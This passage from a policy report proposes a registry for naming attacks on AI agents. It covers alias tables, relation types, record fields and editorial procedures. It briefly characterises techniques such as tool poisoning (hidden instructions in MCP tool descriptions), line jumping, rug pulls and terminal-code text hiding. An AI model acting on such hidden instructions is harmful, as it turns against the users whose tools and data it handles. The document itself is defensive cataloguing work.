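Security companies also give different names to the same hacking groups. Microsoft calls one Russian group Midnight Blizzard, for example, and CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear. Its other names include APT29 and UNC2452. CrowdStrike (2025) announced on 2 June 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to match their names. Neither company wanted to impose a single standard, which CrowdStrike called "not practical" and perhaps impossible.

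By then the companies had reconciled their names for more than 80 groups. CrowdStrike argued that earlier tables mostly relied on researchers guessing from public reports, while analysts from the two companies had worked together directly on this one. According to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025), the security company Secureworks had been publishing a similar table since 2020 and updating it continuously.

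"Reconciled" doesn't always mean that two groups are the same, so the figure of 80 is not a count of exact matches. In the press release, CrowdStrike states that Microsoft's Secret Blizzard and its own VENOMOUS BEAR are one group, but it says only that Volt Typhoon and VANGUARD PANDA are both Chinese state-sponsored groups.

Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* named Google, including its subsidiary Mandiant, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 as further contributors. Sophos noticed that CrowdStrike's announcement mentioned neither.

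A year later, on 24 July, Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) merged the separate systems of Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group into one with new names. APT28, for example, became LAKE RELIC, where RELIC marks a Russian group. Google keeps the old names and other companies' aliases searchable, which is good practice, but warns that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible. CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion* pointed out that security teams now had one more system to keep track of.

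Microsoft and CrowdStrike do not seem to have announced a joint update since 2025. Microsoft still maintains a table of its own names and other companies' equivalents, but its versions are hard to cite. Microsoft (2026) labelled both the 15 January file and the 6 March file "Version 1", although the second is about a tenth smaller.

Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* criticizes the continued lack of a shared public taxonomy independent of the companies. A neutral body could choose less theatrical names, but it would still have to decide which groups match across companies.

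### Groups that overlap without being equal

Companies often disagree about which attacks a group carried out because they have seen different attacks. Suppose company A has investigated break-ins 1 to 4 and attributes them to one group. Company B does the same with break-ins 3 to 6, and company C with 5 to 8. A's group overlaps with B's, and B's with C's, but A's and C's have no break-in in common. If an alias table listed the three groups' names as equivalent, a customer of A could prepare for attacks that only C's group had carried out.

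A correct match between names can later become wrong. Sophos notes that hacking groups work together and change their methods and aims, and that what each company can observe also changes.

The table on Microsoft's website shows how aliases can mislead. It lists CrowdStrike's LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA as another name for four North Korean groups that Microsoft tracks separately: Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. VELVET CHOLLIMA and IMPERIAL KITTEN each appear beside three groups. The column is headed "Other names", with no explanation of how the groups are related. CrowdStrike may be using one broad group where Microsoft uses four narrow ones, or the groups may only partly overlap.

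A program that treated every alias as an exact match would merge all four. Since the table also lists Lazarus as an alias for Diamond Sleet, the program would attribute Moonstone Sleet's attacks to Lazarus. Microsoft's sample search code returns every matching row, so a person who looks up LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA will see all four candidates.

### Five relations for a crosswalk

A crosswalk links entries in different catalogues, and it can avoid this problem by recording how they are related. Five relations should be enough for attack techniques:

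| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example | Can a program chain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | A and B cover the same attacks | "GCG" and "Greedy Coordinate Gradient" | Yes |
| Broader | A covers everything in B and more | ATLAS's "LLM Jailbreak" and Crescendo | Yes |
| Narrower | B covers everything in A and more | Shadowing and tool poisoning, both as Invariant Labs uses them | Yes |
| Overlapping | Each covers some attacks that the other doesn't | "Line jumping" and Invariant Labs' "tool poisoning" | No |
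| Disputed | Sources disagree about the relation | Jailbreaking and prompt injection | No |

Chaining means working out a new link from two existing ones. Microsoft lists COLDRIVER as another name for Star Blizzard, and Google has renamed COLDRIVER to COLD RELIC. If both links mean "same", Star Blizzard and COLD RELIC are the same group. A reader would need that link to connect Google's reports with Microsoft's *Star Blizzard refines phishing and malware delivery with the RedFlick technique* (2026), which still used the name Star Blizzard two months after Google renamed the group.

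If A is linked to B as "overlapping", and B to C, A and C may not overlap, as the three companies' break-ins show. Sharing a broader entry also doesn't establish how two narrower entries are related. For example, GCG and Crescendo both belong under ATLAS's entry for jailbreaks, but they are different attacks.

Even chains of "same" links become less reliable as they get longer. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of five links has only a 77% chance of being right. A program that infers links should therefore mark them as derived and show the steps, so that a person can check them before anyone relies on them.

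Each link also needs a source, a date and the version of any catalogue it refers to. A link from Trail of Bits' name to ATLAS could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| From | "Line jumping", in Trail of Bits' post of 21 April 2025 |
| To | AML.T0110.000, "Definition and Instructions" |
| Catalogue version | ATLAS 2026.07 |
| Relation | Narrower |
| Reason | Trail of Bits requires the attack to take effect before any tool call, while ATLAS covers poisoned descriptions in general |
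| Decided by | The cataloguer's name and the date of the decision |

Recording the version would make it possible to spot stale links, such as ATLAS's link to TA0005. When a relation is disputed, the registry should store each side's position with its source.

An alias table is still useful for searching. Someone who types "line jumping" should find the entry for tool poisoning, with a note that the two overlap. But a program should not use that alias to transfer test results from one attack to the other.

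### How the MISP galaxy links ATLAS techniques

MISP is a platform for sharing threat information, and its galaxies are catalogues whose entries users can attach to their reports. One galaxy is a copy of ATLAS. In the first version of that copy, published by CIRCL, each technique has a name, its ATLAS code, a link to its ATLAS page and a UUID (a long code that software uses to identify the entry).

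"Train Proxy via Gathered ML Artifacts", for example, has the ATLAS code AML.T0005.000 and a UUID beginning a40d6631. A separate field links it to the UUID of "Create Proxy ML Model" with the type "subtechnique-of". The UUID doesn't contain the parent's number, so if MITRE moved the technique, the maintainers could change the link and keep the UUID. A registry could use the same structure with "narrower" or "overlapping" as the link type.

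It would have to add some fields, because the links in CIRCL's first copy have no date, evidence or ATLAS release. The format requires little. IETF's draft specification, *MISP galaxy format* (2023), makes an entry's description and metadata optional.

A copy also has to be kept up to date with the original. On 11 June 2026, MISP's ATLAS galaxy had 91 techniques and sub-techniques, 21 fewer than ATLAS itself had in September 2025. People who used the galaxy to label attacks on agents would have lacked codes for some of those attacks.

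Another MISP galaxy, Agent Threat Rules, contains 336 rules for detecting attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection and tool poisoning. Some of the rules refer to CVE, OWASP or ATLAS entries, which helps readers find related material. But a rule may catch only some forms of a technique, so a crosswalk should not record the rule and the technique as the same.

### Trying the alias test on AI attacks

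AVClass's alias test works because many antivirus products label the same file. Researchers seldom label a shared set of attacks, and treating each paper as a file would give misleading results. Researchers usually use one name for an attack within a paper, so synonyms rarely appear together. Names for different attacks often appear together because researchers compare those attacks in the same experiment.

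If 244 of the 259 AutoDAN papers in Iyer and colleagues' collection also mentioned GCG, the measure would be 244/259, or 0.942, and AVClass's rule would make AutoDAN an alias for GCG.

A shared benchmark run could replace the file. The organisers would give research groups and security companies the same logs, each showing the attacker's input, the agent's tool calls and the result, and each participant would label them with its own names. The organisers could then drop generic labels and calculate the measure in both directions. A high value in both directions would suggest "same", and a high value in only one would suggest "narrower".

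The choice of logs would strongly affect the answer. Suppose 50 logs get the label "tool poisoning", 48 get "line jumping" and 40 get both. The measure is 0.80 in one direction and 0.83 in the other, so the names overlap. If the organisers had included only the 40 logs that fit both definitions, the measure would be 1.00 in both directions and the names would look identical. The benchmark therefore has to include borderline cases, such as a server that changes its descriptions after several calls.

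AVClass's method of removing copied labels would not transfer well. An exact match between antivirus labels suggests copying because companies format their labels differently, but two researchers could easily write "tool poisoning" independently. Language models could label attacks cheaply, but they may share mistakes even when their wording differs. For search methods such as GCG, the logs would also have to include the search, not just the resulting suffix.

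The biggest obstacle is the number of logs needed. With AVClass's threshold, each attack would need at least 21 logs, so covering the 2,360 attacks that Iyer and colleagues kept after review would take about 50,000 logs. A trial of 20 techniques that already have several names, with 30 varied runs of each, would need only 600 logs and would show whether the labels are specific enough to be useful. For the other techniques, language-model matching with human review is more practical.

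## From a new report to a registry entry: a worked procedure

Programs can suggest that two names refer to the same attack, but an editor has to decide what to record. The procedure below is a proposal that no registry uses yet, and all identifiers beginning with "AT" are invented.

### Earlier proposals

The closest existing scheme is Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE), from the security project Bawbel. AVE has 45 records, one for each class of attack on agents, and tool poisoning is AVE-2026-00002. AVE sensibly requires contributors to supply a real case or a working demonstration, but its record format has no field for aliases, and some classes overlap. For example, a poisoned description that the user can't see could go under AVE-2026-00002 or under "Hidden Instruction Concealment" (AVE-2026-00010).

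Each AVE record also has a severity score, which a registry of techniques should leave out. The score depends partly on ten properties of the agent, such as how freely it acts and which tools it can use. The same technique could therefore deserve a low score against a calendar assistant and a high one against an agent that runs code.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers failures of AI systems in general. It originally had two kinds of identifier, one for vulnerabilities and one for reports. AVID-2022-V001 stood for gender bias in one language model, and AVID linked it to two reports, R0001 and R0002, that measured the bias in different settings. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports but no new vulnerability records, because researchers had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

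Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Their own form needs only six answers and can send one report to many companies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally, so it can't check whether somebody has already reported the same attack.

An older proposal, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), called for a separate database of AI vulnerabilities. None of these schemes exists mainly to record which names refer to the same technique.

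### The record

The example is the entry for tool poisoning as Invariant Labs defined it.

| Field | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Five random digits and a check digit | AT-407189 |
| Status | Reserved, provisional, full, merged or withdrawn | Full |
| Preferred name | The discoverer's choice, unless another technique has it | Tool poisoning |
| Aliases | Exact wording, source and relation | "Line jumping" (Trail of Bits), overlapping |
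| Definition | One or two sentences, with borderline cases | Instructions to the model in an MCP tool description, hidden from the user. Excludes instructions in a tool's results |
| Reference example | One documented run of the attack | The first test on Cursor |
| First source | Exact version, date of first posting, date of first complete description | Post of 1 April 2025, which is both |
| Evidence | Setting, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it | Demonstrated; confirmed by Trail of Bits |
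| Links | Code, name, release and relation | AML.T0110.000, "Definition and Instructions", ATLAS 2026.07, narrower |
| History | Each change, with date, reason and editor | "Line jumping" added as an alias |

The identifier contains no year, category or parent, so nothing in it can become wrong. A program calculates the last digit from the other five, as banks do for card numbers, and can then detect any single mistyped digit.

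A preferred name should make sense by itself. MITRE ATLAS has two entries called "Datasets" and two called "Models", which readers can tell apart only by looking at the parent entries.

The reference example would be incomplete even for this famous attack. Invariant Labs published the text of the malicious tool and screenshots of the run, but its account doesn't name the model Cursor was using. The editor should ask for the full log and mark the example as incomplete until the log arrives.

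Links need to identify a release because definitions change. An earlier definition of AML.T0110, preserved in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, covered compromising harmless tools that an agent already used. Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers was malicious from the start, so it arguably didn't fit. The July 2026 definition includes such tools under the same code.

People who submit an attack should have to provide only its name, a source, a short description and an example, and the editor can fill in the rest. Majumdar reports that almost all of AVID's early contributors found its long form a burden, and AVID now has a program that drafts a report from a web address.

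### The order of decisions

A single post can describe several attacks, so the editor should take each one separately through these steps:

1. **Is it in scope?** The registry covers repeatable ways of attacking an agent or the model inside it. Incidents, product flaws and attack tools get no identifier, but the editor links them to the technique they involve.
2. **Is it already recorded?** The editor searches for the source, then the name, then the most similar reference examples. If the registry has the attack under that name, the editor adds the source and stops.
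3. **Is it a new name for a recorded technique?** If so, the editor adds an alias and states how closely the two names match.
4. **Is it a variant or a separate technique?** The two are separate if each survives a defence that fully stops the other. If only the older one does, the new one is a variant. Both kinds get their own identifier, and a variant also gets a "narrower" link to the older entry. For search methods, the editor compares the procedures instead.
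5. **Is the entry provisional or full?** A full entry needs a reference example, an archived source and independent confirmation. An entry with an example but no confirmation is provisional. A name without an example is only a reservation.

If the editor can't decide at step 3 or 4, the attack gets a provisional identifier and a note about what remains to be checked.

### Six reports

Suppose that an editor receives six reports in the same week. The registry already has entries for JailMine (AT-730465) and for Liu's AutoDAN (AT-609255).

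| Report | Decision | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' post on tool poisoning | One new entry, one variant, one reservation | AT-407189, tool poisoning (full after the second report); AT-916023, tool shadowing (provisional); AT-263541, rug pull (reserved) |
| Trail of Bits' post on line jumping | New alias | "Line jumping" added to AT-407189 as overlapping |
| Newest version of arXiv 2405.13068 | Known source, but possibly a changed attack | AT-582395, VulMine (provisional) |
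| Zhu's paper on AutoDAN | New entry with a taken name | AT-158907, AutoDAN (Zhu 2023) (provisional) |
| Trail of Bits' post on terminal codes | Variant | AT-344713, terminal-code hiding (provisional) |
| Pillar Security's report on Deadbugz | Incident that supplies a missing example | AT-263541 changed from reserved to provisional |

Invariant Labs' post names three attacks. It reports tests of tool poisoning and shadowing but only describes the rug pull, so the rug pull gets a reserved number. The editor records shadowing as a variant of tool poisoning.

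Trail of Bits treated "line jumping" as a synonym for the existing name, but the editor marks it as an overlapping alias because the definitions differ in some cases. Trail of Bits' demonstration also confirms that hostile descriptions work in clients other than Cursor, so AT-407189 becomes a full entry.

The revised preprint has a new title, but a search for its arXiv number finds the JailMine entry. The editor adds the new version to that entry as a source. The attack may also have changed, so "VulMine" gets a provisional entry until somebody compares the methods sections of the two versions.

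Zhu's method builds its prompts differently from Liu's, so it needs its own entry. Both methods are called AutoDAN, so the editor also changes the preferred name of Liu's entry, AT-609255, to "AutoDAN (Liu 2023)".

A client that rejected every tool description containing terminal control codes would stop the Trail of Bits version of tool poisoning, which uses those codes to hide text on screen, but not the ordinary version. A client that ignored all tool descriptions from servers would stop both. The editor therefore records the Trail of Bits version as a minor variant of tool poisoning, but mistakenly copies a definition from the post that also covers hidden text in a tool's output, which the tool poisoning entry excludes.

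Deadbugz is the name of a campaign, so it gets no identifier. But the campaign's server carried out a rug pull, and the saved responses can serve as the reference example that the reserved rug pull entry lacked. Invariant Labs keeps the credit for the name "rug pull". The evidence field should record a real attempt with no known victim.

### One merge and one split

A month later, the editor compares the two versions of the preprint. Suppose they describe the same procedure. The editor merges the entries and keeps the older identifier, which has the reference example. The paper's authors now prefer "VulMine", so the editor makes that the preferred name.

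In the same week, a user points out that a client could reject control codes in descriptions but not in tool output. That would stop one attack but not the other, so the editor splits the entry on terminal codes.

| Identifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AT-730465 | JailMine | VulMine, with "JailMine" as an alias |
| AT-582395 | VulMine, provisional | Merged; redirects to AT-730465 |
| AT-344713 | Terminal-code hiding in descriptions and output | Terminal-code hiding in descriptions only |
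| AT-821678 | Did not exist | Terminal-code hiding in tool output |

AT-344713 keeps its number because its reference example is a tool description, and its history includes the date its scope narrowed. If the merge turns out to be wrong, the editor can reopen AT-582395.

### How much work this would be

The collection that Iyer and colleagues studied includes 305 papers dated 2026, gathered by about 10 April. At the whole collection's average of 6.8 attacks mentioned per paper, those 305 would contain about 2,080 mentions, or 146 a week over 14.3 weeks.

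The table compares sorting every mention by hand with using a program that matches the easy ones. It assumes that 25 mentions a week claim a new attack and that the program correctly settles 80% of the other 121. The editor would then sort 49 mentions by hand and check ten of the program's decisions. The 80% is a guess and would need to be tested in a trial.

| Minutes per mention | Hours a week without screening | Hours a week with screening |
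|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 36.5 | 14.8 |

If each claim of a new attack needed an hour, writing and checking entries would take another 25 hours. At ten minutes per mention, the total would be 49 hours without screening and 35 with it. Screening could therefore let one person do the job, but most of the remaining time would go into entries that the program can't write.

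These figures are probably too low for a registry that covers all attacks on language models. The program that Iyer and colleagues used to extract attacks missed about a tenth of them in a small test. More importantly, their collection had only eight of the 26 relevant papers that an independent survey cited. If that share is typical, about 80 claims of a new attack would appear each week, enough work for at least two full-time editors even with screening.

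A registry could keep the work manageable by starting with attacks that hijack an agent or its tools. These attacks made up 16% of distinct attacks in early 2026, which suggests about 13 new claims a week even at the higher estimate. The registry could add jailbreaks, such as the two attacks named AutoDAN, once it had more staff.

### Tests the registry should pass

The registry should run as a six-month trial, with pass marks published beforehand. These marks are judgements, and the maintainers may find good reasons to change them before the trial starts.

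| Risk | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong merges | Two outside researchers check 200 pairs of names that the registry treats as the same | At most 5 wrong |
| Missed duplicates | An outsider submits 50 recorded attacks under invented names | Editors recognise at least 45 |
| Unresolved disputes | Count disputes more than 90 days old | None without a published decision or a "disputed" label |
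| Time to entry | Measure from a complete submission to a public entry | 95% within ten working days |
| Dead links | A program checks every link each month | At most 1% dead, all with an archived copy |

With five errors in 200 pairs, the true error rate would probably be below 6%. The test with invented names matters most, because it measures how well editors recognise duplicates that nobody has pointed out. Whoever writes the submissions should also reword the descriptions, or a simple text search would find the duplicates.

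A program that checks for dead links should also compare each page's title with the title in the record, to catch links that lead to the wrong paper.

### Would a public catalogue help attackers?

Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of AI flaws could become a target for attackers looking for unfixed ones. MITRE lists searching published research on AI vulnerabilities, including for working code, as an attack technique (AML.T0001), and a registry would make that search easier.

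Experience with publishing software flaws is fairly reassuring. Speakers at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum reported that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. But companies can usually fix a software flaw after it is published. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of AI vulnerability and concluded that many can be only partly fixed. A published technique against AI agents could therefore remain useful to attackers for longer.

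This is a good reason to withhold working details, but not to withhold names. Most entries would describe attacks that are already public, and defenders can't check whether they have tested for an attack if they can't identify it. The registry should handle information as follows:

| Information | Access |
|---|---|
| Names, dates, short definition, general type of defence | Public |
| Prompts or code in a published source | A link to the source, with no copy in the public record |
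| Full logs and archived attack code | Vetted researchers, on request |
| Details of an attack that nobody has published | Not stored; the registry only reserves a number |
| Stolen passwords, personal data and illegal material | Never stored |

The last row needs attention at submission. A log of a successful jailbreak can contain material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. FLARE-AI's form includes a question about this in its first step and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. A registry should do the same before anyone can upload a file.

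The public record should also not list which products an attack defeats. A note such as "Stopped by rejecting control codes" is enough to explain why two entries are separate.

### Would fixed names freeze a young field?

AVID's decision to stop adding vulnerability records is the best evidence for this objection. Its maintainers had an established identifier system and more than three years of experience, but still thought it was too early to say what counted as one AI vulnerability. Editors of a technique registry would face much the same question whenever they had to decide whether to record something as a variant or a separate attack.

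However, AVID kept publishing reports, because it could number a piece of evidence without settling the definition. It also stopped treating its own classification as the only one. Majumdar explains that users can now apply several classifications, including their own, to the same records. A registry that ties each name to a reference example can work similarly, because the example stays the same when researchers reclassify it.

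The objection would still be right if entries changed too often to be useful. If the registry had to merge or split more than a fifth of its entries in a year, it should stop issuing new identifiers for techniques. It could then number only individual reports until researchers agreed more closely on what to count.

### Are the existing catalogues enough?

Existing catalogues are enough for many defenders. ATLAS already covers the main ways of attacking agents, and MITRE accepts outside help. A new catalogue could easily make the confusion worse. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend clear criteria for fitting AI weaknesses into existing systems for managing vulnerabilities.

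But neither ATLAS nor AVE records aliases, and both work at the level of broad classes. A researcher who wants to know whether VulMine and JailMine are the same attack can't find out from either. There are two ways to fill the gap:

| | Extending ATLAS | Running a separate alias layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | Low for an alias field; higher for thousands of new entries | An editor, software and funding |
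| Users | Many defenders already use it | Has to attract them |
| Specific published methods | Could make the matrix too large to read | Can hold them without changing the matrix |
| Effect of moving an entry | A sub-technique's code contains its parent's number | None, because the identifier has no parent |
| Who settles disputes | MITRE | An editor, with appeals to outsiders |
| Main danger | Readers treat a member of a category as its synonym | The layer closes when its money runs out |

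An alias layer could also preserve links that ATLAS drops. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a page in MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, still describes AML.T0104. That technique's apparent replacement, AML.T0115.002, repeats much of the old wording, including the same examples of where attackers publish tools. An editor could record AML.T0115.002 as the successor and cite the matching text as evidence.

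It makes sense to ask MITRE for an alias field now, since adding one would help existing users and take little work, and to test the separate layer on agent attacks. If the trial fails, its aliases can still go into ATLAS. If it succeeds, MITRE might be the best organisation to run the layer, provided it kept the independent identifiers and let outsiders hear appeals.
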